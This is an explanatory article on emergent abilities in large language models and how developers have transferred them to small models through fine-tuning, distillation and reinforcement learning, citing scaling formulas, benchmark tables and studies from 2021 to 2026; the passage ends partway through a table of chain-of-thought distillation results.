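# Emergent abilities that were later distilled into small language models

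## What was called emergent, and at what size

A large language model is a computer program that repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, which lets it answer questions, translate or write code. Around 2020 developers began to build much larger models, and researchers noticed that some skills seemed to be present in the large models but missing from every small one. In 2022 a group based mainly at Google collected the reported cases under the name "emergent abilities". Other researchers have since produced several of these abilities in much smaller models by training specifically for them. Forecasters and legislators use a model's size as a rough guide to what it can do, so it matters how reliable that guide is.

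### Parameters, compute and ways of training

Two numbers describe the size of a language model. One is the count of its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it; a "13B" model has 13 billion of them. The other is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model, which researchers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). In training, the model works through a huge body of text cut into tokens (words or parts of words), and an algorithm keeps adjusting the parameters so that the correct next token becomes more probable. If N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, the training compute C is roughly

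$$C \approx 6ND$$

Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain the factor of six in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to compute the model's prediction and about four more to work out how to change the parameters. OpenAI trained the 13B version of GPT-3, a family of models it released in 2020, on 300 billion tokens, which gives 6 × 13 billion × 300 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP.

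Models with more parameters usually take more compute to train, but not always. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter. Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. By the formula, its training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than twice as much as the largest GPT-3. A small language model can therefore take a very large amount of compute to train. Below, "small" means fewer than about 10 billion parameters, unless a study sets another limit.

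After the main training run, there are two broad ways to get a model to do a task. Prompting puts the task into the model's input, often with a few solved examples, and leaves the parameters alone. Fine-tuning changes the parameters by training the model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs or output probabilities of another, the teacher.

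### The 2022 definition and its table

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They argue that nobody could therefore have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. Plotted against scale, test scores stay close to the level of random guessing until a critical scale, then rise well above that level. They trace the idea to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different".

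They then list the abilities reported so far, with the scale at which each one appeared. A selection:

| Ability | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 13B | 2.3 × 10²² | prompting |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3, 175B | 3.1 × 10²³ | prompting |
| Truthful answers to misleading questions | Gopher, 280B | 5.0 × 10²³ | prompting |
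| Telling apart two senses of a word | PaLM, 540B | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | prompting |
| Chain of thought on math word problems | LaMDA, 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | prompting |
| Following instructions for unseen tasks | FLAN, 68B | 1.3 × 10²³ | fine-tuning |
| Eight-digit addition with a scratchpad | LaMDA, 40M | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | fine-tuning |

DeepMind developed Gopher, and Google developed LaMDA, PaLM and FLAN. A chain of thought is a series of intermediate reasoning steps that a model writes before its answer. A scratchpad is similar, but the model learns to write the steps through fine-tuning.

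The entries record two kinds of threshold. For a task such as addition, Wei and colleagues looked for the scale at which scores rise above chance. For a technique such as chain of thought, they looked for the scale at which models start to do better with the technique than without it. "Chain of thought at 68B" therefore means that smaller LaMDA models did no better, or did worse, on word problems when prompted to write out their steps, though they may still have solved some.

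Most of the entries also record what a model does when prompted. Only two of the 23 rows in the full table, instruction following and the scratchpad, are marked as fine-tuning. A prompted result shows what a model can readily do after general training on text, but it is little evidence of what a model of the same size could do after training on the task itself. For example, prompted GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters before it made any progress on three-digit sums, while fine-tuning with a scratchpad began to help on eight-digit sums at about 40 million. (The paper's own list of models gives 57 million parameters for the LaMDA model with that training compute.) On either figure, the fine-tuned model is more than 200 times smaller, and its sums are longer. The comparison is not quite fair, since the small model had trained on this one kind of problem and GPT-3 had seen a couple of examples,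 but a table of sizes leaves out that difference.

The sizes are also coarse, because developers train only a handful of models per family, often with wide gaps between them. Gopher came in versions of 7.1B and 280B with nothing in between, so "emerges at 280B" means only that the ability was absent at 7.1B and present in a model forty times larger. An ability can also be present but unreliable. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites accuracies for three-digit addition of 1% at 6B, 8% at 13B and 80% at 175B. The 13B in the table marks the first signs of the skill, but a user who wanted correct sums would have needed the 175B model.

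### "Beyond scaling" and the case of instruction following

Wei and colleagues thought these sizes could come down. In a section headed "Beyond scaling", they wrote that better data, new network designs or improved training procedures might produce an ability in smaller models, and that once somebody has discovered an ability, further research may make it available at smaller scales.

It is therefore useful to distinguish two quantities. The *scale of first appearance* is the size or training compute of the first model in which anyone saw an ability, and it does not change. The *smallest sufficient scale* is the smallest size or compute known, at a given date, to be enough for the ability, and it can only fall. The 2022 table mostly records first appearances. It is more sensible to apply the label "emergent" to an ability within a family of models trained in the same way, because under a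 literal reading of the definition, the ability would lose the label as soon as one small model had it.

Wei and colleagues take their first example from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests from many researchers. On 14 of its tasks, the 137B LaMDA and the 175B GPT-3 scored near chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters scored above it. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reason may be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages, or the way PaLM splits numbers into single digits. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, because retraining such models is too expensive. PaLM 62B has about a third of GPT-3's parameters, but its training took nearly as much compute, 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP against 3.1 × 10²³. In a later, longer list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei credits three BIG-Bench tasks, including finding bugs in programs,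 to the 8B version of PaLM, which was trained with roughly an eighth of the compute used for the largest GPT-3.

Instruction following is the first clear case of an emergent ability moving to smaller models. Unlike in the cases above, researchers set out to give a smaller model this particular ability.

The 68B figure comes from *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), in which Wei, Bosma and colleagues introduced FLAN. They took 62 existing datasets for language tasks, such as translation or judging the sentiment of a review, and rewrote the examples as plain instructions, with ten wordings per dataset. They sorted the datasets into twelve groups by type of task, fine-tuned a model on some groups, and tested it on a group it had never seen. The fine-tuning made models better at the unseen tasks at 68B and 137B, but worse at 422M, 2B and 8B. They tested no size between 8B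 and 68B. They guessed that learning some forty tasks used up all of a small model's capacity and left none for the general skill of following instructions.

A month later, *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar experiment with an 11B model called T0. Thirty-six contributors wrote a large, deliberately varied set of prompts for the training data. On tasks held out of training, T0 clearly improved on the same model without this fine-tuning, and it matched or beat the 175B GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets. Unlike FLAN, T0 is an encoder-decoder, which processes the input with one part of the network and writes the answer with another. Wei and colleagues note that such models typically gain more from fine-tuning. The T0 result does not contradict FLAN's, since 11B falls between the model sizes tested for FLAN, but it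 does show that 68B was only an upper limit on the size needed to benefit.

The next step used a model much smaller than 8B. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3 models and fine-tuned them on about 13,000 prompts with example answers written by hired labelers. Labelers then ranked competing outputs, and the researchers trained a separate "reward model" to predict the rankings. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which the language model produced outputs and an algorithm adjusted it towards those the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred the outputs of the 1.3B InstructGPT to those of the 175B GPT-3, even when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples.

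Model size fell from 68B to 11B to 1.3B parameters in about six months, but the three results do not measure quite the same ability. FLAN and T0 were tested on giving correct answers on academic datasets, while InstructGPT was judged by people who read its responses to the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers send. Training on the academic datasets helped less with those requests than InstructGPT's training did. When Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the 175B GPT-3 on the FLAN and T0 data, its outputs won only 30% and 27% of comparisons against a common baseline, while InstructGPT won 73%. The 1.3B InstructGPT was also compared with a 175B GPT-3 that had not been fine-tuned to follow instructions. With the same training as the small model, the 175B model beat its original version 85% of the time. The 1.3B result therefore shows that targeted data (examples written or selected to teach one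 ability) can improve instruction following more than a hundredfold increase in parameters, but not that the small model matches a large one with the same training. None of this work used distillation, since the training data came from existing datasets and from people.

All three experiments were public before the 2022 table appeared, so the scale it listed for instruction following was already no longer the smallest known to be sufficient. Wei and colleagues acknowledge this in their text.

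### Whether the jumps are real

There is a more basic objection to the table, which is that the sudden jumps may come from the way researchers score the tests. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo make this case in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They start from the well-established finding that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p of getting any one token right therefore rises smoothly too. Many tests, however, give credit only if the entire answer is right. If an answer is L tokens long, and if mistakes on different tokens are independent, then

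$$\text{score} \approx p^{L}$$

The independence assumption is false, as the authors say, but the approximation reproduces the shape of the published curves. For an answer of ten tokens it works out like this:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all ten are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 80% | 10.7% | 2 |
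| 90% | 34.9% | 1 |
| 95% | 59.9% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90.4% | 0.1 |

The left-hand column rises steadily, but the middle column gains less than three points as the left-hand column goes from 50% to 70%, and about eighty as it goes from 80% to 99%. Someone who saw only the middle column would conclude that the ability appeared suddenly. Small test sets add to the effect, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. The right-hand column, where nearly right answers get partial credit, falls in a straight line as the left-hand column rises.

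Schaeffer and colleagues found that GPT-3's arithmetic jumped with model size when they scored whole answers, but improved smoothly when they counted the wrong digits in the same outputs. When they added test questions, even the smaller models did better than chance. On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple choice, which are both all-or-nothing.

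Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this. Their appendix shows that on six BIG-Bench tasks, the probabilities small models gave to the right answer were improving while their scores stayed near chance. But Wei and colleagues thought this explanation was incomplete. Many of the jumps occur on classification tasks, where the model picks one option from a list, so small errors can't accumulate over a long answer. And on some tasks that require a written answer, the jump remained under measures that give partial credit.

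Schaeffer and colleagues reply that multiple-choice scoring can also produce sharp jumps, since a model gets no credit until it gives the right option the highest probability. When they rescored LaMDA's answers with the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the truth, the jumps vanished. Du and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, applied the same score to two large multiple-choice exams and still found a jump. They used different tests and plotted the scores against the model's error in training instead of its size, so the two findings can both be right. The metric accounts for a large share of the reported jumps, probably including most of those in arithmetic, but not all of them.

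Part of the remaining disagreement is about which measure to trust. Berti and colleagues point out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 gets only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Partial credit rewards this useless answer. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise concludes that the dispute is partly about what counts as mastering a task, and only partly about the mathematics of scoring.

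Berti and colleagues summarise two newer studies that examine many models rather than single curves. Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained 200 to 250 small networks at each of several sizes, identical except for their random starting points. Near the critical size, some networks failed and others succeeded, with few results in between, and the chance of success grew smoothly with size. Large models are too expensive to train more than once per size, so their results could show a jump or a gentle slope by luck. Sun and Wang (2025) compared thousands of publicly available models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them, but they did find a clear gap between models with and without further training after the main run.

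The arithmetic behind the metric critique matters for small models whichever view of emergence is correct. A model that gets 80% of tokens right gets all of a ten-token answer right only about 11% of the time. If fine-tuning raises its per-token accuracy to 95%, that figure rises to about 60%. A modest improvement per token can therefore look like a new ability in small and large models alike.

### The term in 2025 and 2026

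The 2022 definition is still the most common in academic work, according to Berti and colleagues. Van Duijn and colleagues teach it to graduate students in 2026, along with the objection about metrics. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses the word in nearly the same way, for capabilities that do not follow smoothly from scale and that surprise even a model's designers.

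The term has since spread beyond this core meaning. Some writers call any skill emergent if a model learns it from predicting text without being trained for it specifically, whatever the model's size. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by training error instead of size. Berti and colleagues extend the term to models trained to reason at length, and to harmful behaviour such as deception.

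Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, want a stricter meaning of "emergence", closer to the one in physics. As Berti and colleagues present their argument, no one can tell from a curve of test scores, smooth or abrupt, whether an ability is emergent. To show that it is, researchers would have to find a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to the individual parameters. Interpretability researchers have begun to find such evidence for a handful of abilities, but most of the 137 on Wei's list have not been tested against that standard.

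## How an ability is moved from a large model to a small one

The 1.3B InstructGPT learned to follow instructions from examples that people had written. Writing such examples by hand is slow, and many researchers now have a large model write them instead. This is the simplest kind of distillation. Other ways of training a small model differ in who writes the training text and in what feedback the model gets:

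| Method | Who writes the text | Feedback | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation on text | teacher | the teacher's tokens | answers from the teacher |
| Distillation on probabilities | teacher, or an existing text | the teacher's probability for every possible next token | the teacher's parameters or full output |
| On-policy distillation | student | the teacher's probability for each token the student wrote | a teacher that can score any text |
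| Targeted data | people or a program | the written tokens | experts, or a rule for making examples |
| Reinforcement learning | student | usually one score per attempt | a way to check answers |

### The basic procedure

The teacher in *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) was code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model that the researchers presumed to have at least 175 billion parameters. The students were models from Google's T5 and FlanT5 families, with between 250 million and 11 billion parameters.

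1. *Choose questions.* They took about 7,000 training questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level math word problems with known answers.
2. *Have the teacher write several solutions to each.* It wrote 40 per question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
3. *Keep the solutions that reach the correct answer.* About 130,000 of some 280,000 were left.
4. *Train the student on them.* The question is the input, and the solution is the output that the student learns to produce.
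5. *Test on problems of another kind.* They used three other sets of word problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a group of 26 difficult tasks on subjects such as dates and causes.

The third step checks only the final answer, so a solution with faulty reasoning gets through if its answer happens to be correct. Cui, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MIND*, added a separate model to filter out poor reasoning. They also had their teacher, the 235B version of Alibaba's Qwen3, solve each problem in eight styles. They argue that the solution a teacher would rate best may be little more than noise to a small student, so their method gives more weight to the styles that are currently easiest for the student to learn.

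The last step guards against a student that has learned only the quirks of its training set. Fu and colleagues found that scores on GSM8K and on the other word problems stopped moving together late in training. Choosing the 3B student by its results on the other sets lowered its GSM8K score by 2.6 points and raised its score elsewhere by 1.8. But those sets are still school arithmetic, and differ mainly in what the problems are about. The specialised students lost much of their earlier ability on BIG-Bench Hard, a harsher test.

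The format of the training data also matters. Fu and colleagues found that a student model trained with solved examples before each question could afterwards work with or without examples in its prompt, while one trained without them gradually lost the ability to learn from examples in a prompt.

### Two training objectives

In step 4 the student can learn either from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities behind it. Fu and colleagues call these *sample matching* and *distribution matching*. Let x be the question, y₁, …, y_T the tokens of the teacher's solution, and p_S and p_T the probabilities that student and teacher give to the next token. Sample matching makes the teacher's text as likely as possible under the student, by minimising

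$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sample}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

This is the same loss as in ordinary training, applied to text that the teacher wrote. Distribution matching compares the two models' probabilities for every token v in the vocabulary V:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{dist}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \sum_{v \in V} p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

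The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models agree exactly and grows as they move apart.

Suppose a solution begins "To find the total, we" and only three tokens can come next. The teacher happens to write "add". Both methods push each token's score up or down in proportion to its target probability minus the student's current probability. When the student trains on text alone, the target is 1 for "add" and 0 for the other two tokens.

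| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from the text | Push from the probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| add | 0.70 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| sum | 0.25 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| multiply | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.40 | −0.35 |

Both methods raise "add" and lower "multiply". But training on the text alone also lowers "sum", a good continuation, because a single sample doesn't distinguish good alternatives from mistakes. If the teacher continued this sentence thousands of times, "sum" would appear in a quarter of the samples, and the average push would equal the last column. In practice, two long solutions rarely share more than their first few words, so the student sees most positions only once. Training on the teacher's probabilities gives the average push in one pass. This fits Fu and colleagues' observation that the training loss fell faster and further with distribution matching, although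 the two methods ended with similar accuracy.

Training on a teacher's probabilities is not always better than training on plain text. In *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, He, Yen and colleagues (2026) distilled a 7B teacher into a 1B student that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The student got better at reasoning than it did with ordinary training on the same text, but it learned facts more slowly. The teacher's probabilities are concentrated on a few tokens in mathematical text, where the next step is often clear, but spread over many tokens for rarer facts, which the student had yet to learn. For the facts on which the teacher was least certain, the push towards the right token was about half as strong as in ordinary training. The researchers got most of the benefit of both methods by using the teacher's probabilities where they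 were concentrated and the plain text everywhere else. Reasoning scores were then 71% higher than with ordinary training, and factual recall was one percentage point lower.

A simpler compromise is to add the two losses with fixed weights, but developers disagree about whether this helps. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, generally got better students from a mixture than from the probabilities alone. In *Ministral 3*, Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) report that the company Mistral got better students from the probabilities alone.

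### Why outsiders usually get only the text

*Effectiveness of Chain-of-Thought in Distilling Reasoning Capability from Large Language Models* (Do, Doddipatla and Knill, 2025) calls distillation "black-box" when only the teacher's text is available and "white-box" when its probabilities or internal states are. Anyone who can send questions to a model can collect its text. Recording its probabilities produces much more data. For the open Apertus models, *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) reports recording about 131,000 numbers from the 8B teacher for each token of training text.

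Companies that sell access to a closed model have little reason to share its full token probabilities. OpenAI's interface gave Fu and colleagues probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position. They set the probabilities of all other tokens to zero, which did little harm because the top five usually added up to nearly 1. The GPT and T5 models also split text into different tokens, so the researchers aligned the two sequences with an algorithm similar to those biologists use to compare genetic sequences. Where the tokens did not match one to one, they used the plain text instead.

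Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight teacher and read every probability it computes, but they still have to deal with mismatched tokens if the student comes from another model family. A closed model's developer can read all of its probabilities and avoid mismatched tokens when training its own small models, so it can give them a richer signal than a competitor could extract.

The content of the training text still matters when the large model's probabilities are available. Do and colleagues distilled a 7B model into a 1.8B one. The small model's average score on BIG-Bench Hard rose from 17.8% to 23.1% when the training text had no reasoning steps, and to 24.4% when it included them. They reported the best of many saved versions of each student, which probably inflates both results.

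### On-policy distillation

A student model trained on a teacher model's solutions is trained only on situations that the teacher gets into. Once the student makes a mistake that the teacher would not have made, it has to continue from a position absent from its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. This problem gets worse as answers get longer.

On-policy distillation has the student write the text instead. A clear description is Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 article from an American AI company. The student attempts a question. The teacher then processes the attempt and computes how probable each of its tokens would have been under the teacher's own predictions. An algorithm lowers the probability of tokens that the student rates much more highly than the teacher does. The loss is

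$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S}\left[\sum_{t} \log \frac{p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right]$$

where the average runs over texts that the student writes. This is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, known as reverse KL. In the example above, "multiply" adds 0.40 × ln(0.40/0.05) ≈ 0.83 to the reverse KL, while the other two tokens subtract a little, for a total of 0.56. In the original direction, "multiply" had a weight of only 0.05 and contributed almost nothing. Reverse KL therefore concentrates on things the student does and the teacher would not. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) gives this as the reason why developers generally prefer it for models that write text.

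Thinking Machines illustrates the method with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. A 4B student model treated the question as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. A 235B teacher model penalized the words that began the wrong line of reasoning. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the earlier words.

On-policy distillation can save a lot of compute. For an 8B Qwen3 model, Alibaba's developers reported 55.0% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, after training on teachers' text. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% in 1,800. These figures exclude the training of the teacher, which Alibaba already had. Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in its own set-up and estimated that raising a score from 60% to 70% took 9 to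 30 times less compute with on-policy distillation than with fine-tuning on more teacher text. That estimate relies on extrapolation, because the company trained on 400,000 examples and projected the result for 2 million.

On-policy distillation can fail even with a better teacher. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried two teachers for a 1.5B student that the Chinese company DeepSeek had fine-tuned on reasoning traces from its large R1 model. The student did not improve at all with the first teacher, the 7B model from the same DeepSeek series. The second teacher was a 1.5B model that other researchers had made by applying reinforcement learning to the same student. This teacher scored slightly lower than the 7B model, but the student closed more than 80% of the gap between itself and this teacher.

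Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher must reason in a way compatible with the student's and have learned something the student has not. The 7B model had learned the same material in the same way as the student, so its higher score reflected a closer fit to that material. In a reverse experiment that supports this conclusion, they trained the improved 1.5B model towards its own earlier version, and it lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. Training it towards the 7B model, which scored higher than it did, lowered its performance by almost exactly the same amount.

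Long answers are another weak point, although the method was meant to help with them. Li and colleagues cut off the student's solutions at various lengths and let the teacher finish them. After 1,000 tokens of student text, the teacher's continuation was right 37 percentage points more often than the student's. After 16,000 tokens the advantage was 2 points, presumably because the text had drifted too far from anything the teacher would have written. Training worked best with answers of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens and became unstable from 10,000. When teacher and student reason too differently, fine-tuning the student on the teacher's text first helps, so in practice developers often use the two kinds of distillation one after the other.

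In *self-distillation*, teacher and student are the same model, but the teacher gets extra information. According to the Hugging Face community article *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the software company Cursor trains its coding model Composer 2.5 this way. Cursor adds a hint about the desired behaviour to the model's input, and trains the model to match the resulting probabilities without the hint. Self-distillation needs no larger model, but it can only teach the model to do unaided what it can already do with help. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists how to adapt the teacher's guidance as the student changes as an open problem.

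### Training without a teacher

Fu and colleagues point out that their training data could also have come from people, as InstructGPT's did. Targeted data of this kind does not depend on a stronger model, and it can teach things that no existing model does well. For tasks that follow strict rules, such as long addition, a short program can generate any number of worked examples. The method becomes expensive when the task needs expert judgment that no program can supply. It also shares a weakness with distillation on text, since the student learns from situations that somebody else has chosen.

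Reinforcement learning needs no worked solutions at all, only a way to tell whether an answer is right. The model tries each problem several times, and the algorithm compares the attempts. In GRPO, a common version, the push on attempt i depends on how its score r_i compares with the average of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

If every attempt at a problem fails, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has about a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, compared with about 81% for a model that solves it 10% of the time. Reinforcement learning therefore works poorly on abilities that a small model almost never shows, and developers filter out problems that are too hard. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba, when training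 its vision-language models, had a version of its strongest model try each question 16 times and threw out those it always got wrong. Even a successful attempt teaches the model little, because a single score for thousands of tokens does not show which of them mattered.

This is why reinforcement learning so often comes after distillation. Training on the teacher's traces raises the student's success rate enough for it to learn from its own attempts. Li and colleagues' 1.5B teacher was made this way, and the reinforcement learning brought it almost level with the distilled 7B model. Reinforcement learning can also work on a small model directly. Li and colleagues applied it to a 4B Qwen3 model fresh from its main training run, and the model became roughly as good at competition mathematics as Alibaba's finished 4B model with long reasoning turned off. However, the starting model had already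 learned a lot from training on an enormous amount of text.

### When distillation is worth the compute

Developers can also use distillation during the main training run, in place of ordinary next-token training. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when this pays. They trained students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's final loss L_S, meaning its average error in predicting the next token of real text:

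$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1 + \left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\, d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's size, D_S is the number of tokens the student trains on, and L̃_S is the loss it would have reached by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The other letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The formula is the teacher's loss plus a gap that measures how badly the student imitates the teacher. The last bracket shrinks the gap as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The two factors before it widen the gap as the teacher gets better.

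As the teacher improves, its loss L_T falls, but the gap between its loss and the student's grows. At first the student improves too. Beyond a certain point, the gap grows faster than L_T falls, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Busbridge and colleagues call this the capacity gap. That point depends on how well the two models learn, not just on their sizes, because a teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T.

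Lu and Liu's experiments, with a 1.7B student and 24 teachers, agree with this quite closely. A 3.8B teacher trained on 300 billion tokens and an 8B teacher trained on 80 billion were almost equally good at predicting text, and each improved the student's predictions by 4.3%. The strongest teacher, an 8B model trained on 300 billion tokens, improved them by 4.0%. That teacher raised scores on 15 benchmarks by 2.8%, while a teacher of the student's own size raised them by 4.3%. Even a 0.7B teacher with less training than the student gave a 1.3% gain. These differences are small, but they contradict the rule that the best available model is the best teacher.

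Whether distillation beats ordinary training for the same compute depends mostly on whether the compute used to train the teacher has to be counted. Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives the better model if a developer must train a teacher and will use it for only one student. If the teacher already exists, or will serve many students, distillation gives the better model up to a certain amount of compute, which is larger for larger students. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well, because a student with enough data learns more from the text itself than from a teacher's imperfect predictions about it. Their scaling law describes average prediction error, so the comparison may come out differently for a particular ability.

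### How developers make their small models now

Mistral's Ministral 3 models, released with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, were all made from a single 24B model. The engineers first removed the layers and internal dimensions that contributed least, which left a 14B model that performed worse. To recover the lost performance, they trained it to match the 24B model's probabilities. They then shrank and retrained the 14B model in the same way to make the 8B model, and the 8B model to make the 3B model. This took between 1 and 3 trillion tokens, compared with 36 trillion for Qwen3. Before any further training, the 3B model scores higher than the 24B model on a mathematics test, 60% to 56%, but it answers far fewer trivia questions correctly, 59% against 79%. A study by He and colleagues found the same pattern of stronger reasoning and weaker recall.

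*Ministral 3* also reports the capacity gap. The 24B model was a better teacher than the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3 in the main training run, but the stronger model was better in the later fine-tuning. To make versions that reason at length, Mistral fine-tuned the models on reasoning traces and then applied reinforcement learning. After fine-tuning on traces alone, the 3B model repeated itself, sometimes without end. Mistral fixed this by training it to match a larger reasoning model's probabilities instead.

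Alibaba distills larger models into its Qwen3 models of 0.6B to 14B parameters in two phases, according to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). It first fine-tunes the small models on text written by larger ones, then uses on-policy distillation from a 32B or 235B teacher. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) describes a Google model with 2.3 billion effective parameters (5 billion counting its large lookup tables) that roughly matches the 27B model of the previous generation. The report calls its training similar to that of Gemma 3, which used distillation from a large teacher, so distillation probably contributed. The new model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Google has not published how much each change contributed to the improvement.

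Distillation no longer always produces a small model. *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* describes how DeepSeek, NVIDIA and others train several copies of a large model with reinforcement learning, each in a single field such as mathematics or coding, and then use on-policy distillation to combine them into one model of the same size.

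## Step-by-step reasoning in small models

Chain-of-thought reasoning is the best documented case of an emergent ability moving to small models. The 2022 table lists it as emerging at 68 billion parameters. By the middle of 2023, four research groups had trained models of 11 billion parameters or fewer on reasoning steps written by a much larger model. These small models learned to reason in steps, but even the best solved little more than a quarter of the problems on a school math test. Small models became good at mathematics in 2025, once developers had much longer reasoning traces to train them on and began to add reinforcement learning.

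### The first experiments

In *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason*, Magister, Mallinson and colleagues (2022) had the 540B PaLM write a solution to each of the 6,725 training questions in GSM8K, the set of school math problems that Fu and colleagues also used. They put the correct answer in PaLM's prompt, which raised the share of correct solutions from 60% to 79%. In the solutions the researchers checked, most of the benefit came from PaLM repairing a missing or wrong step, rather than copying the answer after the same faulty steps. They threw out the solutions that still ended in a wrong answer and fine-tuned an 11B T5 model on the remaining 5,337. It solved 21.99% of the test problems, compared with 8.11% for the same model fine-tuned on answers alone.

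The source of the reasoning steps made fairly little difference. Training on GSM8K's human-written solutions gave a score of 19.94%, while training on solutions from the 175B GPT-3 gave 18.42%. Many of the student's remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes. When a program recomputed every equation in the student's output and carried the corrected results forward, the score rose from 22% to 38%. The same program raised PaLM's own score by less than two points.

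Two other groups varied the tests and the number of solutions per question. *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) used the 175B InstructGPT as the teacher and GPT-3 models of 0.3B, 1.3B and 6.7B as students, on 12 reasoning tests. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation* (Li, Hessel and colleagues, 2023) used students as small as 125M from Meta's OPT family, on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and simple physics. Before distillation, the 1.3B OPT model did no better than guessing when prompted to reason, scoring 17.9% on CommonsenseQA, where chance is 20%.

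Since the 2022 table compared models with and without chain of thought, the matching control for a trained student is the same model trained on bare answers:

| Student | Test | Bare answers | One trace per question | Many traces per question | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 11B | GSM8K | 8.1% | 22.0% | – | 56.9% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | GSM8K | 6.1% | 6.8% | – | 40.3% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | MultiArith (simple word problems) | 15.0% | 33.3% | 53.3% | 78.9% |
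| GPT-3 6.7B | SVAMP (simple word problems) | 20.7% | 12.7% | 30.3% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | Date Understanding | 14.4% | 60.4% | 83.8% | 73.9% |
| GPT-3 6.7B | CommonsenseQA | 76.2% | 56.8% | – | 61.8% |
| OPT 1.3B | CommonsenseQA | 63.0% | 68.2% | 67.0% | 77.6% |
| OPT 1.3B | QuaRel (simple physics) | 59.0% | 71.2% | 83.8% | 83.3% |
| OPT 1.3B | OpenBookQA (school science) | 60.2% | 50.0% | 67.0% | 71.8% |

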